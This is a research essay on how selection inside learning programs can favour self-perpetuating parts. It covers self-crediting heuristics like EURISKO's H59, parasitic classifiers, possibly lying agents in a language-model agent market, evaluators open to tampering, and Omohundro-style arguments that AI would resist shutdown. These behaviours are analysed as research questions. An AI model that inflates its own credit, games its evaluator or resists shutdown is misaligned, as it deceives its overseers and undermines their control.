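*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest modern relative of the Hayek machine. Its agents all run on the same language model, with fixed weights, but have different written instructions for when to act and what to do. Most are deliberately limited to one tool, one role or short answers. At each step, the agents that judge themselves relevant enter an auction. The highest bidder pays the previous winner and acts, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the task.

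Agents also pay a periodic rent, and the program removes those that run out of money. A language model writes the replacements, either by varying a rich agent's instructions or by correcting a failed agent's. The first time a new agent is eligible, it bids slightly more than its strongest rival, which guarantees it one trial, and it keeps that bid from then on. Qi and colleagues also tried bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's design, but fixed bids worked best. They connect this with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

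On a set of competition mathematics problems, they report that accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 for a single unrestricted agent using the same model. However, their ablation results show that 57.0 was the best run and the average was 43.9, which is below the single agent's score. The market's advantage was clearer on other tasks. In designing data-transfer routes, the market reached an average cost of 673, compared with 930 for a rival evolutionary program. In accelerator design, where lower scores are better, it scored 39.3 against 43.1 for a single agent.

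For financial research, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Average score (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single unrestricted agent | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Full market | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No variants of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

The test had only 20 questions, so each was worth 5 points. Removing the auction lowered the average by less than one question, whereas removing either source of new agents lowered it by about four or five. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the way the system replaces and improves its agents. Qi and colleagues didn't remove conservation or ownership, so they didn't repeat Baum and Durdanovic's most informative tests.

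The system seems to create money, because each new agent starts with a sum and Qi and colleagues describe no matching charge to its parent. The newcomer spends some of that money on its first winning bid, which goes to whichever agent acted before it. An unproductive agent could in principle survive on these payments, and similar exploitation ruined Hayek when new agents brought in outside money. Rent removes some of the extra money. The program also cancels an episode's payments and runs the task again if any agent goes bankrupt, so newcomers that go bankrupt immediately leave no money in the system. Qi and colleagues varied the rent and the rewards but not the newcomers' starting wealth, so the size of its effect is unknown.

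Fixed bids can also let overgeneral agents survive. In the earlier two-state example, an agent that averages 500 like the overgeneral rule can bid just under 500 in both states and stay solvent. It then outbids any specialist in the second state, which can't afford to bid more than the 300 it earns there. The overgeneral agent fails only when a specialist takes over its profitable work in the first state. Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, surviving bids approach the true value of acting in a given situation. But they count only the income an agent earns in that situation, so their proof doesn't cover an agent that makes up its losses elsewhere.

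They discuss collusion only in theory. Payments within a group cancel out, so a group that always loses money in its dealings with outsiders must eventually go broke. A group that breaks even or profits may persist, and may even become a monopoly. In a related experiment on the financial research task, they added an agent with access to every tool. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy while the specialists kept growing.

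Qi and colleagues don't report measuring free-riding. One of their data-transfer runs includes six consecutive turns by agents whose job is to submit the finished program, and these agents may have been making useful checks or acting as needless middlemen. An agent could also profit by lying, which Hayek's blocks did not allow. Each agent decides whether to bid by reading the shared workspace, so a false statement that the work is ready might attract a high bidder. That bidder would eventually go bankrupt, but its replacement might make the same mistake. An experimenter could look for parasites by deleting each wealthy agent in turn, rerunning the tasks, and checking whether the rewards fall.

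## When does selection inside a learner favour persistence over usefulness?

Classifiers, heuristics and trading agents gain unearned credit in different ways but under the same conditions. Biologists expect natural selection wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and the differences affect how many offspring each individual leaves. In a learning program, rules vary, copies keep most of what distinguishes the original, and internal credit decides which rules the program copies. Together, these three conditions produce internal selection, which may serve the fixed goal well. It favors persistence over usefulness only under a fourth condition, that some rules can raise their credit without serving the goal.

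Holland's classifiers meet all four of these conditions. H59 clearly met the fourth, but as far as Lenat reports, it left no copies, so it could persist without spreading. XCS and the Hayek machine keep the first three conditions but are designed to make credit match usefulness more closely.

The fourth condition needs qualifying, because unearned credit affects selection only when some rules get more of it than others in proportion to the credit they have earned. If a bug gave every rule the same percentage bonus, nothing would change, because a rule's share of the copies depends on its credit relative to its rivals'. The effect lasts only if the copies inherit the trait responsible.

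### The Price equation

Around 1970, George Price found a way to split any change in a population's average into two parts. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the result, which amounts to:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + E(w × Δz) / average w

Here z is any measurable trait of a rule, and w is the rule's copying success, the number of copies it contributes to the next generation. The first term, the covariance (Cov), is the effect of selection. It is positive when rules with more of the trait leave more copies than the others, and negative when they leave fewer. In the second term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a rule and its copies, and E is an average over all the rules. Multiplying by w gives more weight to rules with many copies. The second term covers any change in the trait during copying, such as damage from mutation.

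When a trait is either present or absent, z is 1 or 0, and its average is the share of rules that have the trait. *The Price equation program* (2018) shows that if copies never lose or gain the trait, the second term is zero and only the covariance remains.

Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call the equation the equivalent of a tautology and warn that it can fool people into believing they have built a model. Frank agrees that it is an identity, and has called it a mathematical tautology himself, but thinks it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. The warning applies here too, since the equation can't predict that self-crediting rules will take over a program, because someone must first supply the copying rates and specify how they change over time.

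It does help to locate the problem. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025), copying success matches performance only if performance accounts for every force that changes the frequencies. Unearned credit is another such force. If a program copies rules in proportion to their credit, the selection term splits in two:

Cov(credit, z) = Cov(earned credit, z) + Cov(unearned credit, z)

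Suppose a trait lowers a rule's earned credit by 0.1 units and raises its unearned credit by 0.3 units. The trait's covariance with earned credit is negative, but its covariance with unearned credit is positive and larger, so the trait spreads. The rules become less useful even though the program rewards useful work correctly throughout.

### A takeover in twelve generations

Consider a large population in which 10 per cent of the rules credit themselves and contribute nothing to the task. Each of them receives 1.2 units of credit per generation. The other 90 per cent are helpers, which do all the useful work and receive 1.0 each. The program copies rules exactly, in proportion to their credit, and keeps the population the same size. If p is the current share of self-crediting rules, then:

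next share = 1.2p / (1.2p + 1.0(1 − p))

In the first generation the share rises from 10 per cent to 0.12/1.02, or about 11.8 per cent. The Price equation gives the same result. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and dividing by the average credit of 1.02 gives a rise of about 1.8 percentage points.

The ratio of self-crediting rules to helpers starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After twelve generations it has grown by a factor of 8.9, so the two groups are nearly equal in size.

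| Generation | Self-crediting rules (%) | Performance (% of maximum) | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 18.7 | 81.3 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 32.3 | 67.7 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 67.3 | 32.7 | 1.13 |
| 24 | 89.8 | 10.2 | 1.18 |

Over 12 generations, performance falls from 90 to about 50 per cent of the maximum, which is what a population made up entirely of helpers would achieve. Average credit rises in every generation, so a designer who watched only the internal scores would see steady improvement. A smaller advantage delays the takeover but does not prevent it. If self-crediting rules received 1.02 units instead of 1.2, they would take about 111 generations to reach half the population.

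Cutting every rule's score by the same proportion doesn't change how fast self-crediting rules spread. If the program halves all the scores, self-crediting rules receive 0.6 and helpers 0.5, so the ratio is still 1.2. Deducting the same fixed amount from every score makes self-crediting rules spread faster. A deduction of 0.5 leaves them with 0.7 and helpers with 0.5, which raises the ratio to 1.4, and the self-crediting rules then reach half the population in about seven generations. Adding 1 to every score lowers the ratio to 1.1, and they don't reach half until generation 23.

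For the same reason, poor performance doesn't necessarily correct itself. The external payoff may shrink as the helpers disappear, but if every rule's credit shrinks in proportion, the self-crediting rules keep their advantage.

A remedy has to lower the average credit of self-crediting rules relative to that of helpers. Suppose the program audits some rules in each generation and cancels all the credit of any self-crediting rule it catches. If it catches a fraction d of them, their average credit is 1.2 × (1 − d), which falls below the helpers' 1.0 once d exceeds one sixth. An audit that catches one in five would eventually drive them out, as long as it never penalizes helpers by mistake and the rules can't tamper with it.

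Imperfect copying can also limit the spread of self-crediting rules. If 5 per cent of their copies turn into helpers, their share rises from 10 per cent to 70 per cent and then levels off. If 15 per cent do, their share stays at 10 per cent because the two terms of the Price equation cancel at the starting point. In a real program, though, copying errors would also damage helpers and might create new self-crediting rules.

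### Choosing among whole rule sets

The program could instead keep many separate rule sets and copy whole sets in proportion to their performance on the task. Within each set, it would still copy rules according to their credit, so self-crediting rules would keep becoming more common relative to helpers. Selection among sets would counteract this, because sets with more helpers perform better and would be copied more.

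Frank explains how the Price equation handles two levels of selection. One covariance measures selection among groups. The change within each group replaces the transmission term, and the equation can split that change again into selection and transmission. In every row of the next table, 10 per cent of all rules are self-crediting, but their distribution among the sets varies. A set's performance equals its share of helpers, and changes are in percentage points over one generation.

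| Distribution of self-crediting rules | Change from selection among sets | Change from selection within sets | New overall share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of every set | 0 | +1.8 | 11.8 |
| 20% of half the sets, none elsewhere | −1.1 | +1.4 | 10.3 |
| 40% of a quarter of the sets, none elsewhere | −3.3 | +0.7 | 7.4 |
| All of a tenth of the sets, none elsewhere | −10.0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the sets are alike, choosing among them achieves nothing. Selection among sets is more effective when the self-crediting rules are concentrated in fewer of them. In the second row the share rises at first, but it falls to 9.4 per cent by the third generation. The mixed sets get worse and leave fewer copies, while the sets without self-crediting rules stay as they are.

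This recovery depends on keeping the sets apart. If the program shuffled rules among the sets after every generation until each had the same share of self-crediting rules, it would return to the first row each time, and the takeover would proceed at the original speed. Mutation can also introduce a self-crediting rule into a clean set. If every set already contains such rules, the program can favor the cleaner sets but cannot choose a clean one.

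The program must also score each set on the external task. Adding up the internal credit of its rules instead would reverse the effect, because a set in which a fifth of the rules are self-crediting has an average credit of 1.04, compared with 1.00 for a set of helpers. Robert Smith's trial of corporations and Westerdale's proposal for competing groups both depended on differences in what whole groups earned. But a single score for a whole set gives little information about which rules helped, so the program needs many more trials to learn the same amount.

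### Code that does nothing

Genetic programming goes further by scoring only whole programs. It runs each program on a set of test cases, scores the output, and uses crossover to swap pieces of code between high-scoring programs. A piece of code has no score of its own to raise, so the fourth condition seems not to hold.

The programs nevertheless tend to fill up with code that does nothing. Researchers call this growth bloat when it brings no significant improvement in fitness, and they call the inactive code introns, after similar stretches of DNA. An intron might negate a value twice, add X − X to a sum, or follow a test that never succeeds, such as "if 2 = 1". According to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), early studies established that introns make up most of the code in genetic programming.

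One explanation is that inactive code protects the working code from crossover. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces the idea to Andrew Singleton, whom Walter Tackett credited with it. If crossover cuts programs at random points, the cut is more likely to be harmless in a program with more inactive code. The program's offspring then work as well as it did, while a compact program's offspring are often broken.

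Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995), put this into a formula for what they call effective fitness:

effective fitness = f − pc × f × (Ce / Ca) × pd

Here f is the program's ordinary fitness, pc is the probability that it undergoes crossover, and pd is the probability that a crossover in its active code makes the program worse. Ce is the length of the active code, and Ca is the total length. The subtracted part is the expected loss from damage. Nordin and Banzhaf estimate a program's share of the next generation by multiplying its present share by its effective fitness and dividing by the population's average ordinary fitness. The estimate is conservative because crossover occasionally recreates a program it had destroyed.

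A program with a fitness of 100 and 100 instructions, 60 of them active, has an effective fitness of 100 − 43.2 = 56.8 when pc is 0.9 and pd is 0.8. Adding another 100 inactive instructions would raise this to 78.4 without changing the output. If instead 20 of the original program's active instructions became inactive, leaving 40 of the 100 active, and this lowered ordinary fitness by 5 points, the effective fitness would be 95 − 27.4 = 67.6. The program would then perform worse than the original but leave about 19 per cent more undamaged copies.

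The extra code acts through the transmission term of the Price equation. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) assigns the equation's first term to the selection step and its second, the transmission term, to crossover and mutation. Inactive code leaves the program's score unchanged but reduces the average loss of quality between parent and offspring. The fourth condition is therefore too narrow as first stated, because selection can favor a trait that helps programs survive copying even if the score measures only the goal.

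An intron of this kind is self-perpetuating but need not be parasitic, because it takes no credit from the working code and may protect it. However, it uses processing time, and as introns accumulate, more crossovers have no effect, which slows the search for improvements.

Code that has no effect on the test cases can also do harm later. Nordin and Banzhaf give the example of a program that should square its input, but returns X × X if X is less than 4 and 0 otherwise. The test cases use only the inputs 0 to 3, so the second branch never runs and looks harmless, but the program returns 0 instead of 16 when the input is 4.

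### What happened in the experiments

Nordin and Banzhaf tested their account on a population of 2,000 short machine-code programs that could add, subtract and multiply. The programs had to reproduce a polynomial from ten examples. Crossover swapped blocks of whole instructions. To find the inactive instructions, Nordin and Banzhaf replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and checked whether the output changed on any of the ten examples.

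In the first few generations, the programs' errors fell quickly and their length changed little. The active code then became shorter. Finally, total length grew exponentially while the active code stayed short and the average error kept falling. After about generation 15, crossover damaged fewer programs, as the protection theory predicts.

The method misses some inactive code. If one instruction adds 1 to a number and the next subtracts 1, removing either alone changes the output, so the method counts both as active. Nordin and Banzhaf argue that such pairs are rare after the first generations because crossover easily splits them.

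They also subtracted a penalty for length from each program's fitness. A moderate, constant penalty eventually removed the introns, but the population then failed to reach the best solution. They argue that in some cases introns must grow to many times the size of the useful code before the system can find an exact solution. They suggest varying the penalty during a run, for example by raising it towards the end.

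These results fit the protection theory but don't rule out other explanations, because anything that made the programs longer might also have reduced the damage from crossover. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) reports a sharper test in a simulation where small programs compete for resources. Extra code improved fitness when each program could have at most one mutation, but gave no advantage when each instruction had its own risk of mutation.

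Suppose that 50 of a program's instructions are essential. If exactly one random instruction mutates, the mutation always hits an essential instruction in a 50-instruction program, but does so only a quarter of the time in a 200-instruction program. If each instruction instead has a 1 per cent chance of mutating, all 50 essential instructions survive 61 per cent of the time, whatever the program's length.

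Padding therefore protects a program only when it draws damage away from the essential code. The simulation also suggests that scarce computing capacity limits bloat, because programs that had to execute extra code usually lost to shorter ones. Bloat appeared under unusual settings in which no program survived beyond a single generation.

### Other explanations of code growth

It is less certain whether protection explains most code growth. Langdon and Poli, in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), compared runs with and without selection for fitness and concluded that selection caused the growth. Their explanation does not depend on longer programs being better protected. After a while, most of the new programs that survive score the same as existing ones, and there are usually many more long programs than short ones with a given score. A search that wanders among equally good programs therefore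 tends to find longer ones.

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with size. A tree that splits in two at every branching point can take 5 shapes if it has three branching points, and 16,796 if it has ten. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues concluded that this growth was the main cause of bloat under common ways of varying programs. They also demonstrated new ones that produced considerably less bloat.

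*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes a different account of why programs grow, the removal bias theory. According to this theory, inactive code tends to lie in small branches near the bottom of a tree. Crossover can replace such a branch without harm, and the replacement is on average larger, so the undamaged offspring are longer than their parents.

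Crossover may also produce many programs that are too short to work. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reviews a model in which crossover tends to sample short programs. If a program needs some minimum length to be reasonably fit, selection keeps removing those below it and the average length rises.

Harries and Smith added deliberate introns to program trees in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes* (1998), and found that introns cause growth but are not its only cause. Sean Luke rejected introns as the cause in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (2000). In *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003), he instead explained growth by where changes land in a tree. A change far from the root usually affects the output less, and larger trees have more places far from the root. Changes therefore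 tend to disrupt larger programs less, even if all their code is active.

In Luke's explanation, size still protects a program during copying, so selection favors a trait that does nothing for the output, whereas in Langdon and Poli's, long programs have no such advantage and are just more numerous. Several of these processes could operate at once, and the 2025 paper on crossover still lists protection as one prominent theory among others. The mutation test shows that inactive code can spread because it shields a program, but not how much of the growth in ordinary genetic programming this explains.

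### Tierra, where there was no task

Thomas Ray's Tierra is a well-known example of parasites evolving among programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Programs took turns using small slices of processor time. When memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began to remove programs, usually starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Variation came from random bit flips, which were more frequent during copying.

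The first parasites typically appeared within a few million executed instructions, and a single flipped bit could produce one. The original program found its own end by searching for a marker. A mutation could turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end, so the program measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produced offspring of that length, without the copying routine. Tierra prevented programs from writing to each other's memory but let them run each other's code, so these offspring could reproduce by using a neighbor's copying routine.

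Ray's parasites depended on their hosts, so when hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls to a copying routine failed. These errors moved the parasites up the queue for removal, and the hosts recovered. In a run without mutation, the two populations rose and fell in cycles. The model of self-crediting rules lacks this feedback because it fixes their advantage at 1.2 however few helpers remain.

Other programs later resisted the parasites, and some took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Some of these relatives evolved to form groups in which each program could reproduce only next to similar ones. This cooperation lasted until a 27-instruction cheater invaded by intercepting control as it passed between neighbors.

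Tierra satisfies the first three conditions if copying success takes the place of credit. Its programs varied, copies resembled their originals, and some programs left more copies than others. The fourth condition doesn't apply, because the programs had no task beyond reproduction, so the only measure of a parasite's performance against its host's was which left more copies.

Ray considered this essential to the experiment. He explains that in a genetic algorithm the simulator copies the individuals and so sets the standard of fitness, whereas in Tierra the programs had to copy themselves and the standard changed as they evolved. He quotes the theorist Peter Cariani, who warned that such devices would be of little use to people because their criteria might diverge from ours.

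Tierra therefore provides strong evidence that code can evolve to exploit other code, even code it can't overwrite, but no evidence that the exploiting code displaces useful work. An experimenter could test this by giving programs extra processor time for correct answers to arithmetic problems, then comparing the number of correct answers between runs where programs can execute each other's code and runs where they can't.

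## Is a self-perpetuating rule a drive to survive?

Selection inside a learner can favor structures that last over structures that help. ("Structure" here covers anything a learner keeps or discards as a unit, such as a rule, a heuristic or a program.) To call the result a drive to survive is a further step. A survival-like drive is a disposition, built up by selection, to act in ways that keep the structure itself in existence or influence. The argument that learners can produce such drives has four premises and a conclusion:

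1. The structures inside a learner compete for limited resources, such as processor time and places in the population, and internal credit decides which of them win.
2. Some structures can raise their credit without serving the fixed goal.
3. Structures vary, copies inherit the differences, and the competition repeats, so traits that help a structure persist build up over many rounds.
4. Once enough of these traits have built up, the structure has a disposition to act in ways that keep it in existence or influence.
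5. A learner can therefore contain survival-like drives that its fixed goal never specified.

The conclusion applies to parts of the learner and doesn't imply that the whole system acts to preserve itself. If a part's drive makes the learner perform badly, a designer may even switch the whole system off.

### Where the premises come from

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler describe EURISKO's heuristics as competing for "survival and influence", which is the first premise, and their account of parasites supplies the second. For the third, they borrow the biological concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no other strategy can invade once it dominates a population. They expect an open population, with no special limits on variation, to fill up with such strategies. Their example for EURISKO is kickbacks to a favorable judge. They also measure a structure's success by its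 power to affect its surroundings rather than by how long it lasts. By that standard, a heuristic with a Worth of 999 has succeeded even if no rival disappears. But they identify parasites in EURISKO, not drives, so the fourth premise needs other support.

Other writers apply the argument to whole AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* opens with a warning from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that if people program advanced AI incorrectly, natural selection will "favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". Here the competitors are separate machines or products, and people decide which to build again. Inside a learner, whether a rule survives depends on a score that no person may ever look at, so evidence about one kind of competition doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

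Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) comes closer to internal selection. He argues that training tries a vast number of possible policies and refines those that score well. A policy that seeks influence may be among them, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. He says he doesn't know how often this would happen. His version doesn't need the second premise, since the policy scores well by doing the task, at least as long as doing so helps it gain influence.

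The best-known argument for survival drives in AI, from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is based on how a machine pursues its goals, not on competition. Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot and argues that, unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off, try to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviors in. A robot that can predict the results of its actions will predict that it wins no games while it is off, so it will act to stay on. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call arguments of this kind intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and try to formalize them.

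In Omohundro's argument, self-preservation is a means to the fixed goal. *AI prediction case study 5* states that every change makes the machine better at achieving its goal, so all the changes are consistent with its initial programming. The drives he describes are therefore unspecified only in the sense that the designer didn't foresee them. A disposition built up by internal selection need not serve the goal at all. Suppose the chess robot's goal was for games to be won, no matter which machine won them, and it learned that a newer model would win more games in its place. By Omohundro's reasoning, the robot should give way. A selected disposition to stay in place would have no such exception, unless selection had happened to build one in.

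### Three grades of persistence

A structure can last for very different reasons, and it helps to separate three grades.

- A structure merely persists if its effects or its circumstances keep it in place, but it owes none of its traits to earlier success at lasting.
- It shows selected persistence if it has some of its traits because earlier versions with those traits lasted longer or left more copies, over repeated rounds.
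- It shows planned persistence if it represents its own continuation, predicts how different actions would affect it, and chooses among them accordingly.

Planning for survival and being shaped by selection can each occur without the other. An engineer could build Omohundro's robot from scratch, and it would plan for its survival without any history of selection. Selection could also refine a structure for a million generations without producing a plan.

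The line between mere and selected persistence is the hard one to draw, and philosophers of biology have worked on it by asking what a trait is for. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is to do Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of its being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have them, so it isn't their function.

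Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with a story about a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas is escaping because of the break. By Wright's formula, the function of the break is to release gas, which is absurd.

H59 looks a lot like the hose. It kept its high standing by adding its name to lists, and its name was on those lists because H59 was there to add it.

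Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid Boorse's result by defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection favored it in earlier generations. On their account, the break in the hose has no function because it has no ancestors. Justin Garson later allowed that a trait can also gain a function without any copying, when a population of rivals thins out and the trait's effect explains why its bearer stayed. His main example is the brain, which removes some connections between nerve cells and keeps others. Garson's version suits learners well, because many of them discard far more than they copy.

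Selected persistence, as defined above, involves slightly more than a function in Garson's sense, because it needs repeated rounds. To see why repetition matters, suppose that an effective way of staying in the population takes three particular changes to a rule, and that each change turns up in one copy out of 1,000. Producing all three at once would take about a billion copies. If each change helps by itself, finding the first takes about 1,000 copies, and finding each of the others takes about 1,000 more once the earlier ones have become common. The total is about 3,000 copies, plus however many it takes for each change to spread. Selection explains how the finished rule came to have its form only in the step-by-step case.

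### Where the known cases belong

H59 merely persisted. It put its name on other heuristics' discoveries from the start, before doing so had earned it any Worth, and Lenat reports no earlier or later versions of the rule. Garson's account leaves a slight possibility that the self-crediting gained a function later, if H59's Worth of 999 helped it stay in EURISKO while other heuristics were dropped. But Lenat mentions no heuristic that EURISKO dropped in H59's favor. Even if there was one, a single round of retention could have preserved the rule but not shaped it.

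A self-triggering classifier can belong to one of two grades, depending on its ancestry. When crossover first produces a rule that matches its own message, the match is an accident and the rule merely persists. If the rule then takes a share of external payoffs and the genetic algorithm copies it, its descendants inherit the match. After many generations, their persistence counts as selected persistence, because they match their own messages as a result of their ancestors having gained by doing so. Parasitic rules emerged through ordinary breeding in Robert Smith's 1994 experiment, which suggests that classifier systems can produce selected persistence, but his results don't trace the ancestry of a self-triggering rule.

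An experimenter could settle this by recording the ancestry of every rule, waiting until self-triggering rules were common, and then changing one digit in the actions of half of them so that those rules no longer matched their own messages. If the altered rules left fewer offspring while the system's external payoff stayed the same, self-triggering would be helping the rules and not the system.

Inactive code in genetic programming has a better documented history, but its grade depends on which explanation of code growth is right. If programs padded with it spread because the padding absorbs damage from crossover, then shielding is the padding's function. If long programs are just more numerous, as Langdon and Poli argued, the padding is a by-product, like the noise of the heart. If Luke is right, the function belongs to a program's size, whether or not the extra code is active. The mutation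 test in a simulated world showed that padding can spread because of its shielding effect, at least in that setting, so protective code of that sort counts as selected persistence.

Padding is still an odd candidate for a drive. It protects a program as a shell protects a snail, without doing anything, and a survival-like drive by definition requires a disposition to act.

Tierra's programs evolved behaviors for resisting parasites, and some captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. These behaviors built on earlier changes and spread because the programs that had them left more copies. Tierra's programs are the clearest example in this report of a survival-like drive without planning. However, Ray gave them no task, so their drives had no fixed goal to displace.

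The argument needs a case that combines a long history of selection, a behavior, and a fixed goal that the behavior fails to serve. Smith's parasites may come closest, since they held back a system that had a task, but it is unknown whether they had become better at being parasites over the generations.

### One lucky mutation

H59's origin weakens it as evidence of a drive, because the rule came from a single mutation rather than a longer history. The one hint of something more is in *Comparative Ecology*, where Miller and Drexler write that, according to Lenat, EURISKO consistently found ways to get into infinite loops when he ran it for long periods.

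Loops can appear often without building on one another. If one mutation in 10,000 produces a loop and a run tries 50,000 mutations, about five loops will appear, even if none derives from another. If later loops were building on earlier ones, they would contain pieces of them and be harder for the program to detect. Lenat describes neither. EURISKO also produced valuable new heuristics too slowly to give selection much material.

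The objection therefore succeeds against H59 but doesn't refute the third premise, since Tierra shows that code can accumulate ways of lasting. Miller and Drexler distinguish ecosystems, whose members respond to each other, from populations that respond only to fixed outside pressure. This distinction suggests why H59's trick never developed further. Fixed pressure never becomes more subtle, so a trick that beats it needs no improvement. They class EURISKO as an ecosystem because its heuristics could judge and alter each other, but H59's trick worked on a formula that didn't change, and it took the rule almost straight to the maximum score. Tierra's hosts and parasites evolved against each other, so each improvement on one side gave the other something new to overcome. On this reasoning, cumulative selection for persistence is most likely in learners whose structures depend on, exploit or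 judge one another.

### Can a rule represent itself?

A classifier is a string of symbols too short to represent its own future. H59 is a slightly harder case because it added its own name to a list, and a name refers to something.

EURISKO also held much information that a heuristic could have used to learn about itself. The program kept records on every heuristic, and according to Lenat, it at one point defined, without prompting, the set of heuristics that can operate on other heuristics. It kept this category because it found that running them on heuristics took much longer than running them on ordinary concepts.

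None of this means that H59 predicted its own removal. If Lenat had changed the formula for Worth so that the list of discoverers no longer counted, H59 would have kept adding its name to discoveries even though this no longer raised its Worth. A structure that planned for its own continuation would have stopped, or looked for whatever the new formula counted.

Classifiers therefore cannot plan to persist, and there is no reason to think that H59 does. But the fourth premise doesn't require planning. A bacterium swims away from poison without any notion of death, because its ancestors survived by doing the same. A survival-like drive, in the argument's sense, can also work without any notion of survival.

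Even a system that represents itself may not have Omohundro's drives. *AI prediction case study 5* tests his thesis on humans, who can picture their own future. If the drives follow from having goals and the intelligence to pursue them, people should have them too. Yet people are far from maximizing expected utility, and the closest example the paper gives is financial traders, but only at work. This suggests that Omohundro's conclusion needs more assumptions than intelligence and a goal, though it doesn't refute him, because he writes about systems that can rewrite themselves far more freely than people can.

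### Does external payoff starve useless rules?

Holland expected a useless rule to lose its strength, because rules that don't lead to reward gain no strength. If he was right in general, selection would remove exploiters before they could accumulate any traits. Whether this happens depends on how the other members of the population behave, as *Comparative Ecology* shows using the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of computer programs.

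In each game two programs play about 200 moves, and on every move each one either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Miller and Drexler compare three strategies. Suckers always cooperate, and con men, in the simplest version, always defect. TIT FOR TAT cooperates on the first move and then repeats its opponent's previous move.

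A con man averages 5 points per move against a sucker and about 1 against anyone else. TIT FOR TAT averages 3 against suckers and its own kind, and about 1 against con men. If s is the share of suckers and t the share of TIT FOR TAT players, then:

con man's average − TIT FOR TAT's average ≈ 2 × (s − t)

Con men do better as long as suckers outnumber TIT FOR TAT players. In the simulation that Miller and Drexler reproduce, con men first take over a population of suckers. Once the suckers are used up, TIT FOR TAT drives the con men to extinction.

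Starvation works in this example because some players withhold cooperation from those who cheat them. Without such players, a population of only con men persists, even though it averages 1 point per move when it could average 3. A single TIT FOR TAT player that enters this population gets 0 points on its first move and 1 on each of the other 199, an average of 0.995, which is slightly less than the con men around it get. Only a larger group of newcomers, who can cooperate with each other, can replace the con men.

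In the bucket brigade, a winning rule must pay whichever rules sent the message it matched, whether or not those rules were useful, which makes it a sucker in Miller and Drexler's sense. The objection therefore holds for rules that act at the wrong moment and collect nothing, like the one in Holland's example, but not for a parasite that always acts alongside its host.

Starvation may also change which exploiters survive. Parasites that ruin their host lose their own source of credit, so those that take less can last longer. A learner that removes only the most damaging parasites is, in effect, selecting for restraint or concealment, both of which would help a parasite persist. No classifier experiment has tested for this.

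### Protecting the evaluator

Designers can put the code that assigns credit out of the rules' reach, as Lenat eventually did. This blocks the method H59 used. It doesn't stop structures from gaining credit through what the evaluator legitimately measures, so overgeneral rules and parasites that share rewards are unaffected.

A protected evaluator is also subject to selection, as Miller and Drexler point out. Lenat varied the heuristics on EURISKO's protected level, kept those whose effects he liked, and gave computer time to the versions of the program he found promising. EURISKO's internal selection therefore took place inside a second selection process, which Lenat directed toward his own goals.

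That outer process is the basis of a serious objection to the whole argument. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to domestication and argues that where people plan ahead and choose what to breed, even a ruthless market need not favor selfish traits. Dog owners, for example, tend not to breed dogs that bite them. The paper agrees with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AIs went "feral", meaning they reproduced and competed without human supervision. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* likewise holds that the outcome depends on what the selection was for. Optimizing a system for task performance gives different results from selecting it for surviving on its own.

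Breeders can only act on what they notice, though. Lenat and his colleagues found H59's fault only by watching the rule at work. If they had trusted the score, they would have selected for self-credit. The domestication argument is strong for visible traits like biting, but much weaker for a trait whose only visible sign is a good score. Protecting the evaluator is therefore a separate safeguard from inspecting the high-scoring rules, and a learner with thousands of rules may have a well-protected evaluator but little inspection.

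Omohundro expects advanced systems to face the same difficulty internally. They will need something like a police force or an immune system so that their parts can explore many strategies without cheating the measures of success. They will also have to keep the police from becoming corrupt, which is Lenat's problem repeated in the mechanism meant to prevent cheating.

### Is "drive" only a description?

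The question may only be about what the word "drive" means. Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which is broad enough to include a river's tendency to reach the sea. Miller and Drexler write that evolutionary game theory needs no assumptions about motives or values, although it is natural to think in terms of a "survival motive".

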